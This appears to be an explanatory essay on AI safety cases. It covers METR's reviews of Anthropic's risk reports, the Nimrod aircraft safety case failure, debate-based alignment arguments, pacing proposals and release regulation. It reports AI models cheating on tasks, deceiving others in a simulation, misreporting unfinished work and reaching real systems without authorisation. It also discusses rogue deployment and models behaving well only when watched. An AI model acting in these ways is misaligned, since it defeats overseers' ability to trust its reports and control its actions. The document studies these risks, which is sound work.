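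METR had two reasons for its uncertainty. First, it expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that many of Anthropic's scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. Second, the assessment had missed some misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR had run the two sets of tests differently. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more than 10 per cent of the time. Outside testers had also caught it deceiving others in a simulated vending business. METR did not consider these examples signs of a coherent hostile goal, but it worried that other misbehaviour remained undiscovered and that some of it might be worse.

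METR's other large objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who said whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools. Anthropic reported that none thought so, but according to the model's system card, three had first called it likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers in the follow-up conversations, whose influence worried METR. METR doubted that a small survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability even without that problem. It wanted Anthropic to make checkable predictions about which long tasks the model would fail, and thought tests strict enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities were still feasible.

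Anthropic privately told METR that its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than the published score. This made METR slightly less concerned about the model's ability to carry out such tasks, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. A reviewer who reports before release doesn't have this evidence.

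Anthropic revised this report too, and METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. But the number of issues is a poor measure of safety. One of the minor issues concerned Anthropic's statement that, in the exceptions it knew of, the model had not actively tried to obscure what it was doing from a monitor that could read its reasoning. METR objected that the model often excused unfinished work in its reasoning with phrases such as "directionally correct". METR withdrew the objection after the revision, but it still lists the excuses as clearly misaligned behaviour.

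The reasoning in this report was weaker than in the first, by METR's ratings. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of 15 claims, compared with three of 16 the previous October. The comparison is rough because the claims were different. The seven include three pathways that METR marked down because they all depended on the alignment assessment.

### Automated research and four companies, May 2026

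In a separate argument in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic maintained that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR reached that verdict even after Anthropic had given it additional non-public material. The conclusion could still be true, since METR's verdict was about the argument for it.

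In the same month, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which presented its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's. The report came from the exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR called it a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment", its term for agents running without permission. Besides testing the companies' models, METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a knowledge-graph summary of the report. The summary also states that 16 per cent of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

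According to URIBurner's summary, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. So an agent might have been able to start running without permission, but probably could not have kept going for long if people tried to stop it.

This is compatible with METR's less alarming verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports, because a small rogue deployment that staff can find and shut down is far from a catastrophe. METR's four-company exercise also left out indirect ways in which AI might undermine human control. These seem to include some of the pathways in Anthropic's reports, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, which a model can do without a rogue deployment. The exercise therefore can't show whether those pathways are safe.

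### Misalignment in the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, which it called Model 2 and did not plan to release.

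The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities that would let them do harm without detection. Anthropic also argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and it expects little harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. It argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from either kind. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and argues that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from this kind.

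Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking it has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on any one reason, but "very unlikely" based on all four together.

Whether the four add up in this way depends on how independent they are. If models can recognise tests, the alignment assessment is less informative, and so is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, to the extent that it rests on similar assessments. Anthropic lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that covert abilities are stronger than it believes or might change suddenly as models grow.

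Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. On that reading, the conclusion that the risk is low depends mostly on the first of Anthropic's eight claims.

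The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

A reviewer's agreement that depends on the models' limits no longer applies once the models pass those limits. In October 2025, METR had also cited Opus 4's limited abilities as a reason for reassurance, and a year later Anthropic had much more capable models.

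### How fast AI is speeding up research, November 2026

The August report also covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research until developers could no longer keep it under control. Anthropic had updated its early-warning threshold for this risk since its previous risk report. In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

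The disagreement was over whether the speed-up from AI had reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In public, Anthropic said the speed-up was large but less than a factor of two. In the private report, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

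The public statement was consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than two. But METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader of the public report would have thought that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, when Anthropic itself was unsure whether it had.

METR published an assessment of the acceleration on the same day. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the models appeared to have made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two. METR was confident that growth in training compute was not the explanation, and guessed that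 much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

METR cautioned that progress might be slower on messier work than on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. It also noted that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. METR's staff disagreed somewhat among themselves. They understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon.

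Even so, Chan and Huamani quote METR's judgement that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This criticism is more serious than most of METR's earlier ones because METR found that Anthropic had given the public a misleading impression of the evidence. In its reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, METR had mostly argued that Anthropic inferred too much from its evidence.

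Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have read the same material differently.

### Agreeing with the conclusion, doubting the argument

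METR has come to rely less on Anthropic's arguments when agreeing with its conclusions. In October 2025, METR thought the evidence was good enough to support Anthropic's conclusion. In March 2026, it agreed partly because nothing had gone badly wrong in public use, and in October 2026, it agreed mainly because of the models' limited capabilities.

The most likely explanation is that the models improved faster than the evidence about them. A weak model can't do much damage whatever its goals, so it matters little if nobody knows what they are. As models become more capable, a developer has to rely more on safeguards and on evidence of good behaviour, and METR has doubted that evidence from the beginning. METR may also have become stricter, or its reviewers may have looked for different things. Nobody can tell from the published reviews how much each of these explanations contributed.

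METR's most consistent finding is that Anthropic cannot be sure its tests would expose a model that hid its goals. METR raised this problem about Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and in October 2026 it still thought Anthropic was far from being able to confidently rule out misalignment. Anthropic's internal reviewers also endorsed the pilot report's risk estimate but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. These criticisms are better supported than the shared verdict that risk is low, because METR could identify specific gaps in the reasoning and Anthropic could answer them. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews of their report, though not with every concern.

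Reviewers can conclude that a model's risk is probably low even if the developer hasn't shown that it is. Buhl and colleagues recommend that people deciding whether to use a system assume it is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, which means the developer must show that the risk is low. Anthropic's February argument about automated research failed by that standard, whatever the actual risk was.

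METR's agreement is also limited evidence about the risk itself. In its public reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR has never concluded that the risk was high, so nobody knows how well it would assess a dangerous model. If it would probably call the risk low in that case too, its agreement is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would detect a higher level of risk.

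It is also unclear how much risk "low" allows, so two organisations can agree that a risk is low while their estimates of it differ tenfold. Buhl and colleagues attached a yearly probability to the risk in their imaginary case, but Anthropic did not commit to a specific level in advance in its pilot report. In March 2026, METR complained that Anthropic had never indicated what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Cotra adds that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

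METR and Anthropic also rely on much of the same evidence, so they may both miss the same problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given it one. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its July search had missed some. The missed records contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

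The fourth incident happened during a test in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR took some reassurance from the model's weeks in public use without a major incident. METR's statement was accurate because the January incident didn't occur in public use, but the incident shows that an absence of known incidents is weak evidence when nobody has searched all the records. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

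## How far can safety cases and their reviews be trusted?

The best-documented failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that entered RAF service in 1969. Its safety case had an independent adviser, and officials signed it. About 18 months after it was finished, a fire destroyed a Nimrod and killed its crew. The authors had listed the hazard that caused the fire but had never properly assessed it.

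### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 took on fuel in mid-air over Afghanistan. Some fuel probably overflowed into a bay in the lower fuselage and touched a pipe at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) traces the danger to three decisions by the manufacturers, who fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, connected another system to it in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's summary.

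In September 2002 new regulations required safety cases for military aircraft, to find dangers like this before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, when it decided how to handle the remaining hazards. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

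BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. Haddon-Cave recalled in his 2017 speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The ministry's team later rated H73 as "Tolerable".

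| Organisation | Part in the safety case | What the report found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Author of the first two phases | It rushed the work, made errors of fact and analysis, and misled its customer about the open hazards |
| The ministry's Nimrod team | Author of the third phase, and the customer that signed off the first two | It put a fairly junior person in charge, failed to read BAE's reports carefully and underrated H73 |
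| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | It sent a badly briefed person to the key meeting and signed off without reading any of BAE's reports |

The day after the Haddon-Cave report came out, BAE Systems acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009).

Haddon-Cave also blamed the attitude of most of the people involved, who treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The flying record was much weaker evidence than they supposed. Part of it dated from before the refuelling equipment was fitted, and from before the RAF used its ageing Nimrods heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Even if conditions had not changed, 30 years without a failure would give about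 an even chance of another 30, by Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for systems about which nothing else is known.

The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years, which made things worse. A 1998 report had already warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety. Of the ten people Haddon-Cave singled out for criticism, eight had worked on the safety case and two had run the logistics organisation during the cuts.

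He still saw value in safety cases and believed that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That claim is credible, despite the hindsight common in inquiries, because H73 was already on the list. He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them in-house and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the equipment. Aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's base had taken no part in writing the original, and few of them knew it existed.

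QinetiQ's part is the most troubling for anyone relying on outside review. As a separate company, it would have met even the strictest requirement for assessor independence in the engineering standards. Those standards can keep an assessor out of the author's chain of command, but they can't ensure that the assessor reads the reports.

Haddon-Cave listed 12 similar faults that were common in other safety cases in the armed forces. Consultants who had never seen the equipment padded their reports to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. After the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". But both inquiries followed disasters, so they cannot show how many safety cases are bad, or how many accidents the good ones have prevented.

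### Authors who look for support

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects to asking people to argue that a system is safe. Even careful and honest authors will then look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Haddon-Cave had much the same complaint about military safety cases, which he called "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they were written to argue that a platform was safe instead of to examine what might make it unsafe.

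AI researchers have raised the objection independently. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" on developers, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk from the start of development. Their reply describes a good safety case, but Greenblatt's worry is about how the task of writing one affects developers.

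One remedy is to change what a safety case claims. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York told Haddon-Cave's inquiry that an author should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to go further and rename safety cases "risk cases". The ministry rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

Another remedy is to have someone else try to show that the system is unsafe, as the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming argument did when they wrote counter-cases. Clymer and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2024 that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that the ministry turned them down. But the ministry rejected a new kind of document that its own side would write, and that decision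 is weak evidence about whether a second team should argue against the first.

The DeepMind review suggests what this remedy can do. DeepMind had already published half of the doubts on the reviewers' list, so writing a safety case had not stopped it from seeing problems. But it had not estimated how much risk those problems left. A hostile reviewer is useful for making that estimate because they have no reason to want the doubts to be small.

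But the author's bias takes effect before a reviewer sees anything, because the author chooses which hazards to investigate, which tests to run and what to hand over, as BAE Systems did. A hostile reviewer is biased too. A counter-case needs only one strong doubt, and no safety case is free of doubts, so someone determined to reject a system can usually find grounds. The decision-maker needs enough skill to judge between the two sides. Kelly lists a shortage of people who can challenge an argument, rather than write one, among seven common traps in safety case work.

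### How little anyone has measured

Most of the evidence that safety cases work comes from people who use them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for safety cases, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

Better evidence would be hard to get. A disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha is so rare that many years without another would be likely with or without safety cases. Governments also tend to introduce safety cases after an accident, along with other reforms, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. Practitioners' good opinion of safety cases is weak evidence too, because accidents are so rare that someone who approves a flawed case usually gets no sign of the mistake. No accident exposed the flaws in the Nimrod's safety case, for example, until 2006.

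It should be easier to study whether reviewers find the important flaws. Researchers could plant known flaws in a safety case, give copies to several teams, count how many each team found and compare the teams' verdicts. No second team reviewed DeepMind's argument, and no parallel team reviewed Anthropic's risk reports alongside METR, so neither review can be compared with another team's.

Safety cases are difficult to review. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They cite Kelly's observation that reviewers often have to find the argument in the paperwork before they can criticise it. Some give up and comment on the presentation instead. Authors also forget that reviewers know the system less well, and leave out what a newcomer would need.

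Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of this work. They turned published criteria for a good assurance case into formal rules, each linking a criterion to problems a reviewer might find and possible remedies. They gave four models these rules and asked them to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the models' strengths and weaknesses by topic.

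DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models found and described some real problems, but they also made things up, and some of their comments were too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues concluded that models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

All four models are now well out of date, so their ranking matters less than what the study measured. A review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss a fatal flaw. Models have an obvious advantage in cross-checking 500 pages against 400 documents because they don't tire, and one might well have flagged that 40 per cent of the Nimrod's hazards were still open. But it could not have detected a worry among aircrew that nobody had written down.

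A language model that reviews another language model's safety case may share the weaknesses it is supposed to find if developers trained the two in similar ways. The pharmacy chain's monitor had a similar problem, because it relied on the same faulty leaflet as the chatbot. If the company also used the reviewing model to help write the safety case, the review may repeat mistakes made in the writing.

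### Safety cases for highly capable models

Advocates of safety cases for AI often point to their use in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues examine this argument, which holds only if AI developers adopt the methods that made safety cases useful in those industries, and not just the name and the diagrams.

They give several examples of what AI researchers have changed or left out. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning successful arguments into fixed standards, although flexibility was much of the reason for preferring safety cases to rules. Hilton and colleagues at AISI divided the work into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that decisions made at one stage affect the others, so an author who treats the stages separately can miss dangers that arise from their combination.

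They also criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that evidence about a company's organisation and training culture matters only for less capable systems. They argue instead that the more capable a system is, the more its safety depends on the people who build and run it. The Nimrod crash supports this argument, because the technical facts about the hot pipe had been available for years and the organisations failed to act on them.

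More conventional safety engineering might still not be enough for AI. Engineers developed these methods mainly to manage complicated machines made of parts they understood, such as fuel pipes, which behave the same whether or not an inspector is looking. The central worry about a highly capable model is that it might behave well only when it infers that someone is watching. A hazard log and a good safety culture would help a developer notice that problem but would not solve it.

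AISI and others have published sketches of arguments that might. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the argument is that the right training can make a model honest. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and training rewards the one that wins. If it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one, the best strategy should be to tell the truth. The sketch has four main claims:

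1. The model has become good at the debate game.
2. A model that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The model will not become significantly less honest while it is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

A developer could test the first claim directly. The second is much harder to establish, because the developer has to infer the model's character from its score in a game, and a model might win by persuading the judge of something false. The fourth claim limits the argument to settings where an occasional mistake is tolerable. Somebody will probably catch a research assistant's mistake, but a single mistake might cause serious harm if the model controls a weapon or its own monitoring software. The sketch identifies research problems that developers would have to solve before the argument could be convincing. Until then, they could use it to plan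 how to find out whether such a model is safe, but not to justify a release.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues that the difficulty starts earlier. Long is a doctoral student among the safety engineers at York, where Feakins and Habli also work. He doubts that anyone knows how to apply safety engineering methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work, because even the first steps raise unsolved scientific questions in agent foundations. Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on the world around it.

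An engineer first draws a system boundary, which separates the system from its surroundings. A boundary that is too small omits risks the designer is responsible for, while one that is too large makes the designer answer for things nobody in the company can control. The engineer then describes the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system will work. For a self-driving car, that might be motorways in dry weather.

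A capable AI agent can make it hard to define both the system and the conditions it will operate in. If the agent writes a program that keeps running on a customer's computer after the agent has finished, or helps to train its own successor, the developer has to decide whether the program and the successor are part of the system. The operating conditions are also hard to fix because, unlike a car, which cannot rebuild the road, an agent with enough access can change the permissions and software that were supposed to limit it. Identifying hazards is a more fundamental problem. If a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm, one of the most important for a misaligned model would be having a dangerous goal, and nobody can yet look inside a model and reliably tell whether it has one.

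In practice, people can often draw a usable boundary without settling the theory. DeepMind's reviewers described a system of 11 components around Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was enough to show what the tests had left out. A boundary drawn by hand can be wrong, as it was when Claude reached real systems from tests that were meant to be cut off from the internet, but an ordinary engineering check could have caught that mistake. Long's objection is therefore strongest for future models that can reshape their own surroundings, and weaker for models whose developers still control what they can reach.

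*Embedded agency as a lens on LLM systems* is more pessimistic. Its author doubts that anyone can give strong assurances about a system that wasn't designed for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that it is correct. If such assurances are possible, the author still doubts that the methods will arrive in time. This is a high bar, because engineers assured most aircraft and power stations without such proofs. But those engineers understood the parts. Bloomfield and Rushby advise trusting an AI model as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems, which becomes harder as the model becomes more capable than its guards.

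An author can make a sound safety case for a capable model when safeguards limit the damage it could do. Nobody has shown how to make one for a model capable of causing a catastrophe and defeating its safeguards. This gap matters most for proposals to use safety cases to set the pace of AI development.

### Halting development until reviewers agree

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when developers reach given levels of capability. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when institutions cannot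 keep up. Leicht adds that nobody knows how to do this.

Under safety-case-based pacing, a company that wants to deploy a model must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

This rule has several attractions. A company stops only when it cannot explain why its model is safe, and starts again when it can. With a fixed pause, a government has to decide in advance how long everyone should stop, and Leicht thinks that halting and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. The rule also gives companies that want to move quickly a commercial reason to pay for better safety research. It would also help outsiders hold companies to their word. Dario Amodei rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that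 Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). At present, Anthropic itself would judge whether that was the case.

Westover (2026) argues against the rule on behalf of the AI Futures Project, where Lifland also works, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that even if somebody had a magic box that perfectly predicted whether deploying a model in a given way would directly cause harm, it would be a mistake to block only the deployments it flagged as dangerous.

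Part of Westover's reason is that even if a company discovers how to build a dangerous model and never deploys it, someone else could steal the recipe. He cites press reports of outsiders getting into Anthropic's systems. He also compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. A driver who knows exactly where the edge is could still go over if the brakes work less well than expected.

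A better-written rule could deal with much of this. The top-level claim could cover training, internal use and the security of the company's secrets. Clymer and colleagues said their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. A margin, like the allowance for future improvements in Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case, would help with the cliff. Reviewers could demand a margin large enough to cover the time a company needs to stop, but somebody would have to forecast how fast models will improve, and recent forecasts may not be a good guide if AI is speeding up the research.

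Two of Westover's other points are harder to answer. First, a promise to stop later, once things become dangerous, is difficult to believe, whereas a company that slows down now gives something up and so shows rivals and foreign governments that it is serious. A sudden, late halt might also leave no time to negotiate. Second, the rule could discourage companies from releasing models or running risky tests, such as tests of hacking ability, since any bad result could stop their work. The public would know less about what the most capable models can do. Reviewers could require the tests, but a company would still have a reason not to look very hard for bad results.

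Westover's second main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on judgements without clear principles behind them, while companies and investors pressed them to say yes. Westover expects the result to be safetywashing, in which companies carry on as dangerously as before but with a stamp of approval.

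One reply to Westover is that if nobody can make a convincing case for a dangerous model, reviewers should reject every case and development should stop. Westover predicts that reviewers would not apply the rule so strictly. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether reviewers would reject a case when a great deal of money depended on their decision.

Existing reviews do not settle how far reviewers can be trusted. METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic, but none of them could stop the company's work, so nobody had much reason to fight over them. Even so, METR's need for good relations with AI companies has affected some of its smaller decisions. If it could halt development, it would face much more pressure and have to rule on questions where honest experts disagree. The adviser on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case signed without reading the reports, even though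 far less was at stake commercially.

Westover adds that because the judgements would be unprincipled, it would be hard to write an industry standard or a law defining an acceptable safety case. Auditors might then be stricter with one company than with another for reasons unrelated to safety. Requiring companies to state a numerical risk, as Buhl and colleagues did in their example, would make the cases easier to compare but not easier to judge, since no developer can measure a yearly probability of one in ten million. Having two teams review each case separately might help more, because large differences between their verdicts would show that the judgements were inconsistent.

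Westover also acknowledges that the rule might stop development for too long, which could let an adversary build powerful AI first and would delay the benefits. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies to worries of this kind that the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping it too little. She also thinks people are unlikely to fail to restart something so useful. This is a good answer to the worry about delay, but a weaker one to the worry about an adversary, who might carry on while everyone else had stopped.

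How long one country could halt AI development without falling behind depends partly on its lead over its rivals. Westover thinks the United States is several months ahead of China, and further ahead than it looks, because much Chinese progress draws on American work. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less to copy or steal. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, no safety-case rule that applied in only one country could provide enough time.

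A safety-case rule can be combined with other ways of slowing AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the principles of Amodei's second essay on pacing, which combines risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators with a speed limit. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Westover's first objection applies mainly to using safety cases alone, and he agrees that risk assessment should help to set the pace. A speed limit would also protect against reviewers who approve too much, as long as companies could not use an approved safety case to avoid the limit.

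Westover would start with limits that don't require anyone to judge a safety argument. One would bar companies from using any model in AI research until it was six months old. Another would cap the computing power they use for that research, perhaps at a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or at zero. An inspector could check such limits more easily than a safety case, and Buhl and colleagues concede that this is true of rules in general. But the limits would restrict safe and dangerous work alike, and somebody would eventually have to decide when to relax them. Westover wants a science of risk assessment to guide that decision. No such science exists yet, and he doesn't think the slowdown should wait for it.

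## When must a system have a safety case or a review before release?

California and the European Union allow a developer to release even the world's most capable AI model before anyone outside the company has accepted an argument that it is safe. The developer must assess the worst risks and report on them, and the largest companies have promised to get internal approval for their most dangerous models. Britain has stricter rules for some much simpler products. If an NHS hospital in England licensed the pharmacy chain's chatbot, the chain and the hospital would each have to write a safety case before any patient used it.

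| Rule | Document | Must an outsider review it? | When is it due? | If the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Model Report, sent to the AI Office | Outsiders must test most models, but nobody has to approve the report | Before release, or up to 15 business days after it if an interim report comes first | The developer must not proceed |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency report, published online | No | By the moment of release | The developer follows its own framework |
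| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capabilities Report and, above a threshold, Safeguards Report | No | Before release, or during development for the most dangerous models | OpenAI should hold the model back |
| NHS standards | Two clinical safety case reports | The hospital checks the manufacturer's report | Before the system goes live | The hospital should not switch it on |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Application for authorisation | Yes, the government | Before the vehicle drives itself on public roads | The government refuses |
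| British defence procedure | Safety case report | A safety committee does, with an independent auditor on some projects | Before trials and before service | The responsible official does not sign |
| British offshore law | Safety case | Yes, the Health and Safety Executive | Before operation | Nobody may run the installation |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but developers must meet the duties whether or not they sign it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those that don't sign have to show in some other way that they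 comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

A signatory must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and the steps the developer took to assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also decide what level of risk it will accept and explain why the model meets it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company does this. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding.

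Those are most of the parts of a safety case, including the expiry conditions that reviewers found missing from DeepMind's argument about scheming. A developer could submit a good safety case as its Model Report. But the duties differ from those in a safety case regime in two ways.

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that its safety chapter applies to providers of models "and not AI systems". They must still consider how others may build a model into larger systems, but the Model Report they write is about the model. The same model can be harmless on a pharmacy's website and dangerous with permission to change a cloud provider's settings, and the Code doesn't require a Model Report for either use.

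The other difference is that nobody has to accept the report, so the developer can send it and release the model without waiting for an answer. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after launch if it has already sent an interim version, and by then millions of people could be using the model.

The code does require outsiders to test most models. A signatory can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. But the evaluators only have to test the model, and do not have to review the safety argument. A company could therefore meet the requirement without anyone independent checking whether the test results support its conclusion, the question on which DeepMind's argument did worst.

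Each signatory judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead if it finds that it isn't. The Commission can overrule that judgment later. Its enforcement powers, including the power to order a recall, were due to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Although a recall would come after release, recalling a company's main product would be ruinous enough that the threat would make most companies careful.

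OpenAI also commits to updating its Model Reports if something materially undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks, such as further training or a serious incident. Otherwise, it considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The second exception is practical, but it leaves the old report unrevised during the weeks when the old model is still in use.

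### California, New York and Illinois

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The pharmacy chain has no duties under the law because it bought its model rather than training one.

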